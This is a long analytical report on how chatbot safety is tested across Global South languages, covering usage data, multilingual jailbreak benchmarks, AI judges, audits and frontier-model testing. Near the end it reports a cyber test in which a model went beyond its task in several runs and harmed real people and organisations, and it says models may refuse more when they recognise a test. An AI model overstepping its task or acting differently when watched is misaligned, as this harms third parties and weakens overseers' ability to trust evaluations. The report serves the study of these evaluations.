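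Most of that gap comes from differences in method. Statcounter counts outgoing clicks and puts DeepSeek at 0.01% both in Africa and worldwide. DeepSeek's referrals have almost vanished from its data everywhere, so the African figure is little evidence of how much Africans use it. Microsoft counts visits and still detects DeepSeek, but its data come from Windows computers, which few people in these countries own. Microsoft also doesn't specify whether "market share" means a share of users, visits or time.

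Agreement between the two sources can also be misleading. In 2025, Statcounter attributed 89.3% of chatbot referrals in China to DeepSeek, almost exactly Microsoft's figure. But Statcounter's published table covers only DeepSeek and five American chatbots. It leaves out Chinese competitors such as Doubao, which gets more than 90% of its use within China, according to Liu and colleagues. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft's data are limited in Russia and Iran, and to some extent in China.

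Microsoft sells AI products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its president, Brad Smith, used the African figures to argue that American companies face subsidised Chinese competition and that African countries need more investment. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, told the Financial Times that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to determine whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa.

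Both sources miss some of the most common ways people use chatbots. WhatsApp users can talk to Meta AI in the app without visiting a chatbot's website. AP reported that DeepSeek's popularity in many places coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Microsoft's method starts with desktop computers, so only its mobile scaling factor could account for someone who uses just the assistant on a Huawei phone. When a business builds its own assistant on a downloaded model, its customers may never learn which model it is. Simons said that cost pushes Africans towards open models such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese ones, and that some use African models such as InkubaLM.

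The choice of source could decide what a regulator does. Suppose that DeepSeek complied with 40% of harmful requests in Ethiopia and every other chatbot with 5%. The usage-weighted rate would be 5.0% using Statcounter's share for DeepSeek and 11.3% using Microsoft's share of 18%, so only the first would meet a limit of 10%. The number of people affected might still be small. Microsoft estimates that 6.8% of working-age Ethiopians use AI, so if 18% of those use DeepSeek, they make up about 1.2% of the working-age population.

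### Kenya, Nigeria and three larger markets

Estimates of how common AI use is in Kenya differ widely. The Citizen's *Kenya ranked the world's top user of ChatGPT* reports data publisher DataReportal's finding that 42.1% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share of any country. Microsoft estimates that 8.1% of working-age Kenyans used any AI tool in late 2025.

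Part of the difference is that one figure covers internet users and the other covers everyone of working age. That would explain the whole gap only if about a fifth of working-age Kenyans were online, and Microsoft puts internet access across the Global South at about 66%. The other likely causes are that people who answer online surveys are unusually keen internet users and that a measure based on Windows computers undercounts use in a country where people mostly go online by phone. The true figure is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two.

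Estimates for Nigeria differ even more. MEXC reports a survey finding that 88% of Nigerian adults use AI chatbots, which Condia, a technology news site, attributes to Google and Ipsos. Microsoft's estimate for early 2026 is 10.1%, according to iAfrica. The 88% figure almost certainly describes Nigerians who are already online, and Google, which commissioned the survey, sells one of the chatbots. A ministry could use the survey as evidence that Nigerians who are online have taken up AI quickly, but not to estimate what share of all adults use it.

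For India, Brazil and Indonesia, Microsoft's estimates for late 2025 are 15.7%, 17.1% and 12.7%. Its report doesn't break these down by chatbot, apart from a shaded map of DeepSeek's share. Statcounter found in 2025 that ChatGPT led referrals in every G20 country except China, including these three. That is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT belongs in a test for these countries, but it doesn't show how many people use Meta AI, which is available in WhatsApp, a hugely popular app in all three. A tester in Jakarta or São Paulo can be confident about putting ChatGPT first but would largely be guessing how much weight to give the other chatbots.

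### From brand to version

Testers who know which brand people use still have to find out which model they get. Most people get whatever the free tier provides. In Zou's survey, 32% of ChatGPT's American users had a paid plan, as did 34% of Claude's and 18% of Gemini's. The share for Copilot was 28%, but most of those people got their plan through an employer or school, which may have its own settings. A benchmark that tests only the flagship model may therefore test a product that most users of these services don't pay for. The paying share is probably lower in poorer countries.

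A ministry should count users if it wants to know how many people are exposed to harmful answers, and messages if it wants to know how many harmful answers there are. Counting messages could give the free tier less than two thirds of the weight. If each paying customer sent three times as many messages as a free user, paying customers would account for about 59% of ChatGPT's traffic.

People may also misreport what they pay for. In the same survey, 20% of DeepSeek's users said they had a paid plan, although Microsoft had described the chatbot in January as entirely free. Some may have been thinking of payments for the API, or DeepSeek may have introduced a charge since January. Fewer than 200 respondents had used DeepSeek, so only about 40 people reported having a paid plan.

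Regional offers make it harder to divide users into free and paid. OpenAI sells a low-cost plan called Go, which sits between its free tier and its more expensive Plus and Pro plans. If a phone company includes a paid plan in its contracts, many people who have never bought an AI subscription may use a better model than free users in a neighboring country. A tester who signs up in London or San Francisco could miss the offer.

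A product can also route messages from a single account to different models. Suppose a chatbot sends 90% of messages to a small model that complies with 12% of harmful requests and the rest to a large model that complies with 4%. If harmful requests are split the same way, the product's failure rate is 11.2%, but a researcher who tests only the large model through the API will report 4%. If the company instead deliberately sent sensitive requests to the large model, and 80% of harmful requests went there, the product's rate would be 5.6%. Outsiders can measure the combined rate by testing the app, but they can't calculate it from tests of the separate models unless they know how the product routes requests.

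Companies can also replace the model behind an unchanged name such as "ChatGPT". Microsoft's reports show how much this can change capability, though not whether it changes safety. GPT-3.5, once the best model on ChatGPT's free tier, scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-4o, which OpenAI later gave to all users, scored 75, and GPT-5 scored a perfect 100. Microsoft partly attributes a surge in AI use in South Korea to the better models, so an update can change usage shares as well as test scores.

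### Seven chatbots and an election

Testers and companies can disagree about what the product is, as they did over a test of chatbots' answers about American elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the November 2026 midterms. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an article for the US broadcaster NPR, that 14% of October's answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

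Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This is plausible, because an app can search for current information and carry instructions to send voters to an official website, while a bare API request may do neither. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. That answers much of the objection, although publishing both interfaces' answers to the same questions on the same dates would settle it. Microsoft instead said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

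If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, leaving out Claude would reduce the headline error rate from 14% to about 11%. Keeping Claude but weighting the chatbots by Zou's American usage shares would also give roughly 11%, if the rest of the market performs as well as the four chatbots without published rates. Anthropic's objection therefore matters much more for Claude's reputation than for a statement about chatbots in general.

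Researchers and Meta had a similar argument in 2024. The Las Vegas Sun published an account by a team that had tested AI models on election questions through the models' developer interfaces. Experts rated half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 invented a service called "Vote by Text" for Californians. Meta replied that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and not what the public would use to ask such questions. The team had acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but pointed out that chatbots and other services run on the underlying models. Both positions are reasonable, because the test could show what an app built on Llama 2 might tell a voter but not how many voters used such an app.

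Encarnación and colleagues found in an experiment with GPT-5.3 Instant that app and API results do not always differ in the same direction. Researchers will keep using APIs because APIs let them automate thousands of requests and specify the exact model. A sensible compromise is to run the full benchmark through the API and repeat a sample of it in the app. If the results differ, claims about what the public sees should rest on the app result.

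The results of two election tests can also be closer than they look. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found problems in 29% of answers to generic English questions, but more than half of the flawed answers were only incomplete or unclear. ISD judged that 12% of all answers could seriously mislead a voter, close to the nonprofit's 14%.

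### Ten chatbots and a teenager

When CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys, Google objected that the model tested was out of date. Anthropic's objection to the election test was about the interface, so researchers can check it by asking the same questions in the app. To check Google's objection, they would have to run the test again on the current model, and Google may have changed the model again by the time those results come out.

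Between the tests in December 2025 and publication in March 2026, Gemini's share of Statcounter's referrals rose from 4.74% to 8.65%, and Claude's rose from 1.07% to 2.91%. By publication, any usage weights from December would have been out of date, as the models were.

Weighting this test by use would be hard because the main sources leave out 13-year-olds. Microsoft's estimates cover people aged 15 to 64, DataReportal's start at 16, and Zou surveyed adults. The American adult figures can still give a rough idea of how much the weights matter. Perplexity and Meta AI had the most alarming scores, helping almost every time, but each is the main assistant for less than 1% of adult users, so together they would add about one percentage point to a usage-weighted rate. The rate would depend mostly on ChatGPT, which helped in 61% of cases and would add about 35 points.

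That calculation could be badly wrong for teenagers. Very few survey respondents name Meta AI as their main assistant, but a fifth of Zou's respondents had used it in the past month, and a teenager who spends hours in Instagram or WhatsApp might come across it without looking for a chatbot. A company may also treat a teenager's account differently from an adult's. Writing "I am 13" in an API request only tests how the model responds to that sentence, so researchers need a child's account in the app to find out whether the product's protections for children work.

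### What companies promised in New Delhi

Developers could settle most of these arguments, because they can see which model answered each message and roughly where the user was. In February 2026, AI companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which include publishing aggregated data on how people use their systems.

Some data have appeared since then. Microsoft released its first-quarter estimates in May and its second-quarter estimates in September, but it was already publishing this series before the commitments, so the releases can't be attributed to them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) was published at the end of June with data that researchers can download. It shows that since July 2023, ChatGPT has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower levels of human development. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language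 other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. An English-only benchmark therefore leaves out the main language of most of ChatGPT's adult users.

OpenAI reports regional growth relative to July 2023, not numbers of users. A country that goes from 10,000 users to 100,000 therefore shows tenfold growth, while one that goes from 10 million to 20 million shows only twofold growth, although it has added far more people. The analysis also combines the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, excludes users under 18 and omits which models answered the messages. A tester in Nairobi can learn from it that ChatGPT is growing quickly in Africa, but not how many Kenyans use it or which version to test. A monthly table of each country's active users and the share of its messages that each model answered would supply both without identifying anyone.

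## What safety tests in the languages of the Global South have covered

Since 2025, researchers have published more than a dozen safety tests in languages of the Global South, from Amharic to Telugu. A tester in Nairobi who can't find out which chatbots Kenyans use could still borrow results from one of these, ideally one in Kiswahili. In the larger tests, though, researchers seldom consider what people in a region use when they choose models. Those tests also give conflicting results on whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English will refuse it in another language.

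### An expectation from 2023

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) led many researchers to expect models to be less safe outside English. It introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. In a first experiment, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to 55% as the languages became rarer online. Researchers call such languages "low-resource" because developers have little text in them for training. The usual explanation is that companies do most of their safety training in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) still warns that safeguards can weaken in other languages.

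This gap is much smaller in newer models, at least on MultiJail. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of the Kiswahili prompts. When *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) repeated the test on recent models in English and four low-resource languages, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of prompts, with 13.0% in Kiswahili and 17.4% in isiZulu.

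*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also used MultiJail, but found that DeepSeek failed only about 3% of the time, one of the lowest rates among five model families. DeepSeek did worse in English than in low-resource languages. These findings conflict with the previous result, which suggests that DeepSeek is the model to worry about in East Africa. The two teams may have tested different releases, and their judges may have used different standards for what counts as a failure. A ministry that read only one of the papers could form a firm but mistaken view of DeepSeek.

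### Answers that are neither harmful nor refusals

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed African test, covering Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Kiswahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. Native speakers corrected machine translations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts, and adapted the harmful ones to African settings. Writers in Nigeria added 343 new prompts, which translators localised for each language. Another version of these new prompts mixes English with the African language, as many people do in conversation.

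Akinode and colleagues sorted responses to harmful prompts into harmful answers, refusals, and "deflections", in which the model missed the point. The table gives the averages for the 16 models in their main results. These averages exclude isiXhosa because its data are incomplete.

| Response to a harmful prompt | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refusal | 78.1% | 62.7% |
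| Deflection | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The difference between English and the African languages would be small if a benchmark counted only harmful answers, but large if it counted refusals. A fifth of the answers are neither failures nor refusals, so the failure rate does not equal one minus the refusal rate.

The averages also combine models whose results differed in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers more often in the African languages (32.6%) than in English (13.9%), while Google's Gemma 3 gave them less often (15.6%, compared with 26.1% in English).

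Many models seem safer in a low-resource language because they don't understand the question. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four small models identified the intent of English requests 99.2% of the time, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, which would count as an improvement on most benchmarks. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the multilingual model Aya 101 similarly appeared 35 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English, but the paper warns against treating such a difference as safety without checking comprehension. GPT-4o Mini got worse, from 18% to 41%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little.

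*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a case in which AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages, complied with a dangerous request in English. Given the same request in Twi, a language of Ghana, the model made up scripture.

Newer versions of a model may understand more prompts. xAI's Grok-3 deflected about half of the Nigerian writers' prompts in Amharic and gave harmful answers to 13.1%. The newer Grok-4.3 deflected 27% and gave harmful answers to 18.4%.

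Akinode and colleagues also argue that translated prompts underestimate the danger, because models failed more often on prompts adapted to include African names, places and institutions. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers in the seven African languages rose from 15% on the translated prompts to 28% on the adapted ones. But its rate in English rose more, from 3% to 23%, so much of the increase probably comes from the extra detail rather than the language. There is still a good argument for local prompts, since Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, concluded that safety tools often miss culturally specific harm, such as a scam that works only in one country.

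### Models that do worse in English

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest test of whether English safety results hold in other languages. They put MultiJail's 315 prompts to 16 models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Bengali and Javanese. They ran most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each configuration. Twenty-two configurations did worse in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

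A check found misunderstanding in only 2.2% of Grok's answers, so it doesn't explain this result. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations again did worse in English, but eight of GPT's had replaced eight of Grok's in that group.

The 22 of 61 are mostly one company's models counted at several settings, so they don't represent a third of the market. Grok is also the main assistant for fewer than 2% of American users in Zou's survey, so its reversal would hardly affect a usage-weighted rate in the United States. The reversal still shows that English is not always the safest language.

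Some of the differences come from faulty prompts. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which is safe to explain. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 original prompts as harmless or mostly harmless.

Model rankings can also reverse between English and Indian languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma 3 refused 72% of harmful prompts in English and 93% in Kannada, while Alibaba's Qwen3 refused 81% in English and 64% in Kannada. Sarvam-M, built in India, varied less, refusing between 77% and 82% in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Telling a model it was being tested raised refusals for every combination of model and language. If models can recognise a benchmark without being told, real users may see lower refusal rates than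 those published.

*AIR-BENCH Live* is more useful for Latin America because it covers Spanish and Portuguese, along with Japanese and English. It compares 14 models' English scores with their scores for all four languages combined. A quarter of the combined prompts are in English, so this comparison understates the difference between English and the other languages. On a scale where 1 means the model always refuses, Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in the other three languages, while DeepSeek V3.2 rises slightly, from 0.49 to 0.53. The average drop is only about 0.04, excluding GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which got perfect scores because filters on their APIs blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Opus 4.8's score therefore doesn't measure how often the model itself refuses, and it can't be used to compare the model with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

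The failure rate in another language could be higher than the English rate for one model and lower for another, and the gap may change when a company updates its model. A ministry therefore can't correct for language by adding ten points to every English failure rate.

### Who marks the answers

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Singapore's AI safety institute with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The ten languages included Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi.

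The governments tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, to compare different designs and approaches to refusal. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. The report calls them only "Model A" and "Model B", so a Kenyan agency can't tell which one to avoid. It also lists both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion, so it isn't certain which Mistral model the governments tested.

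The exercise was partly a test of AI judges, which did badly in several languages. The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the judge rated the answer safe because of the warning. In *TukaBench*, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of three native speakers 80% of the time in Kiswahili but only 57% in Amharic. Some judges also fail to give a verdict. In early trials for *AfriGuard* (2026), a benchmark for ten African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked.

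Human reviewers also face problems. Canada's team found that one prompt meant to test for copyright violation asked about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The ranking of models can depend on how a safety measure is calculated, even when everyone agrees on which responses are unsafe. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten "widely deployed" models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The measure was the share of prompts handled safely in English that got an unsafe answer after translation. The average ranged from 21.9% for the best model to 44.4% for the worst. But nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the measure in three different ways from the same responses.

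An invented example shows how this can happen. Model X handles 90 of 100 English prompts safely but fails on 27 of those 90 in translation, a rate of 30%. Model Y handles only 60 safely and fails on 15 of them in translation, a rate of 25%, so Y looks better. Another tester counts only the 50 prompts that both models handled safely in English. If those 50 include 10 of X's failures and 13 of Y's, the rates are 20% and 26%, and X looks better.

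The models in this test may also be rather old, since Welo Data (2025) announced a study of ten models and 79 languages in November 2025, and a later press release connects Migone to the company. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps that more of this data could fill. In Welo Data (2026), the unsafe rate for hate and discrimination is below 10% in English but 40–50% in several low-resource languages.

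Rankings are sometimes more stable than this. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, had two AI judges mark the same 15,822 responses. One found 53.6% unsafe and the other 50.0%, but they ranked the models almost identically. Together with Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment on scoring rules, this suggests that changing the judge can affect a ranking less than changing what the judge counts.

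### Which models the testers chose

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the most deliberate attempt at regional variety. It tested 21 open-weight models, including Airavata from India, Jais and Silma from the Middle East, Bllossom from Korea and Rakuten's model from Japan. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Airavata was an extreme case, but in general, how often a model refused harmless prompts barely predicted how often it complied with harmful ones.

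The prompts were in English, but Airavata's developers built it for Hindi, so its results may not be a good guide to how it responds to Hindi speakers. The 21 models also represent where developers work rather than which models people there use. The usage data don't show how many people these models reach.

The table compares the main tests.

| Test | Models | Stated reason for the choice | Languages |
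|---|---|---|---|
| Akinode and colleagues | 16 in the main results | Range of providers, open and closed models, several generations | English and seven African languages |
| Migone | 10 | "Widely deployed" | English and 78 low-resource languages |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16, in 61 configurations | Closed models have "the most users and impact" | Ten, including Kiswahili, Bengali and Javanese |
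| Vij and colleagues | 2 | Comparison of designs and approaches to refusal | Ten, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi |
| *AIR-BENCH Live* | 14 | "Recent" models | English, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | Range of sizes, generations and regions of origin | English |

None of these reasons refers to use in a particular region. Migone and Zhang and colleagues come closest, but a single list can't match the usage of every language community in a test. Several of the lists still represent the leading brands reasonably well, because they include GPT and Gemini models, and ChatGPT and Gemini lead in most of the usage data. The joint government test matches the usage data less well, because Google's chatbot runs on Gemini, not Gemma, and Mistral isn't among the leading chatbots in the African data.

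A bigger problem is that the tests miss versions people use. They mostly access models through APIs, which leaves out Meta AI inside WhatsApp and the assistants on cheap phones. The DeepSeek model that complied most often in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit did so for 29.7% of harmful prompts, but it has only 7 billion parameters and is not the model in the DeepSeek app. Companies also withdraw versions during testing, as xAI did with Grok-3 and Grok-4 while Akinode and colleagues were studying them. Their paper refers to thirteen models, names fourteen and gives results for sixteen, which suggests that such a list is hard to keep current.

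In Ethiopia, which version of a model people use can matter a lot. On prompts translated into Amharic, DeepSeek-3.2 gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2 and 22% for the older GPT-4o. In English, the rates were 0%, 1% and 3%, respectively. Suppose that 18% of Ethiopian users choose DeepSeek, the higher of the shares reported from Microsoft's data, and everyone else uses ChatGPT.

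| Results used | ChatGPT model | Usage-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.2 | 0.8% |
| Amharic | GPT-5.2 | 5.2% |
| Amharic | GPT-4o | 21.6% |

If nobody used DeepSeek, the middle figure would be 2%. The dispute over DeepSeek's share therefore changes the result by about three points, while the choice of ChatGPT version changes it by about 16. These numbers are rough because each rate comes from 100 prompts and the AI judge was least reliable in Amharic, but the version effect is too large to be due to chance.

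Companies could run country-by-country tests themselves, but Popken and Raman (2026) report in *Building LLMs?* that no company they spoke with said it had evaluated harms in numerous countries at once. They also interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries and found that those in the Global South tended to use language models for more ambitious work, sometimes in place of scarce lawyers or teachers. An error there could do more damage than in a country where people can easily get a second opinion.

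### Who would pay for an audit

These benchmarks all test models, but many people encounter AI through a system that a government or hospital has built. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published audits of such systems conducted by someone other than the operator. They found fewer than twenty in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

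One of their own audits examined a model that a Latin American government was using to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model's headline score was 0.94 out of 1, but it had missed about one in four of the children who were in fact separated from their families, rating them as not at risk. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

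Audits are probably scarce, as the count suggests, but the count is rough. The paper describes only eight cases that fit its strict definition. Two are unpublished, and three of the other six tested commercial face or speech recognition services in India. The paper found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, but it doesn't describe a systematic search that others could repeat.

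Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the cause is a lack of funding rather than skill. They say auditors appear when someone with power over a system demands an audit and pays for it. Their best evidence is thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including farming and government-service chatbots in Kenya. Germany's development agency backed the work, and the developers shared code, data and models.

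The costs of *TukaBench* also support them. *TukaBench* paid native speakers $0.20 for each response they labelled, so three labels for each of 1,500 responses cost about $900. That excludes salaries and computing, but a ministry could afford it.

Other evidence is less favourable. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access. Two of the Latin American audits had funding and skilled auditors, but the public never saw the reports. The thirteen assessments aren't evidence that funding builds local skill either, because the money went to the authors' own organisation, Eticas, based in Barcelona. Skill does seem to limit testing in the smallest languages, which Akinode and colleagues left out because they needed annotators they could reliably recruit and check.

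The authors also have a stake in the answer. Eticas conducts audits, Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors, and the paper recommends that funders require more audits. They disclose all this, and it doesn't make them wrong. Funding is probably the main obstacle to better tests in Kiswahili, Hausa or Hindi, where testers can find native speakers and buy access to the models. For systems that governments already run, money would achieve little unless the contract also guaranteed access and publication.

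## The case for testing the most capable models

An agency that can't find out which chatbots people in its country use can still learn from a test of the world's most capable model, even if almost nobody there uses it. A model's abilities limit how much it can help with a crime. New abilities usually appear first in the most capable models, and cheaper models and those anyone can download catch up within months. A test of the best model today therefore shows roughly what will soon be widely available, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare.

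The case for testing the most capable model is strongest for things that most models still can't do, such as carrying out a long attack on a well-defended network. A chatbot that can't find flaws in software can't help anyone break into a bank that way, even if it complies with every request. The case is weaker for harms that require little ability, such as encouraging a teenager to stop eating. Models have been able to write convincing phishing emails for years, and in Anterola and colleagues' rough estimate of AI-assisted cybercrime, low-skill crime accounts for most of the added harm.

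### Where new abilities appear first

Hacking is a clear recent example. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier frontier models. AISI tested a newer version a month later, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed a simulation called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before, so a test of older models would have suggested that AI could not carry out this kind of attack.

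The best models are also improving quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best model is about 1.8 times as capable on AISI's measure as the best model four months earlier.

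### How long the delay is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The gap is 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch earlier estimated the lag at three months.

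*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay for individual models. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days between when a publicly available closed model first scored as high and when the weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

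Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can handle. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
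| Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | General capability, Amazon Ergo at release | 175 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task | about 4.4 months |
| AISI, as reported by Semafor | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

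Open models take longest to match frontier models on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, whose questions they have seen. If so, public scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The delay also varies widely around the average, from 64 to 175 days among the five releases for which Raschka gives a delay at launch, so an agency that counts on four months may get only two. Suppose a company releases a new model on 1 March and testers publish their results six weeks later. Banks then have about eleven weeks to prepare if an open-weight model catches up four months after the release, but only about three if it catches up after 64 days. Criminals who can get past the closed model's safeguards can use it as soon as it is released.

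Some dangerous abilities have already spread to open-weight models, although a high general score doesn't prove that a model has a particular one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Price is also becoming less of a barrier. Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30% of the price.

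### Versions that no customer has

A model's developer may never sell the version that best shows how capable it is. Developers usually train a model to follow instructions and then add guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum places maximal capability evaluation between those two stages, when the model is typically at its most capable and refusals don't mask its abilities. Testers can fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), refine their prompts, and add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. The results help the developer decide what safeguards and security the model needs.

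These results show how a model behaves under test conditions, which can differ from those in a released product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models, which is standard in cyber evaluations according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incident is good evidence of what Mythos 5 might do in those conditions, but it doesn't show that Claude exceeds its task in a fifth of customers' conversations.

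Removing the guardrails may still not reveal everything a model can do. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should also train versions to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and test those, because otherwise they will underestimate what someone else could get the model to do. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was little public evidence that it was following through. The essay appears to date from around 2025, so practice may have changed.

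A reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolding for it. This is a serious problem for any claim to have found a model's limit. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing for a specific attacker instead of one with unlimited resources. That attacker might be someone who misuses the API, or a thief who has stolen the weights but lacks the computing power or data to retrain the model much. "Most capable" then means the most that this attacker could get from the model, which testers can at least try to measure. Two teams that assume different attackers will still report different limits for the same model.

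### Models that stay inside the company

Even a thorough test just before release may come too late. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argued this in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The main danger from cars and toys is to the customer, but a powerful AI model could do serious harm before it has any customers. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals while the company was using it for its own research. The risk of theft lasts for as long as the model's weights exist, even if the company withdraws the product.

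METR still considers testing before release necessary. It also recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before many employees start using the model, and that they try to forecast those abilities before training.

Testing the most capable models matters more if companies keep those models to themselves. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates, including over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the company. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test scores, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of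 the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, the site for AI developers.

An outside researcher trying to test the most capable model may therefore be testing only the most capable one on sale. The estimates of the delay have the same limitation because they count from release dates, which unreleased models don't have. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the full delay longer than the published one.

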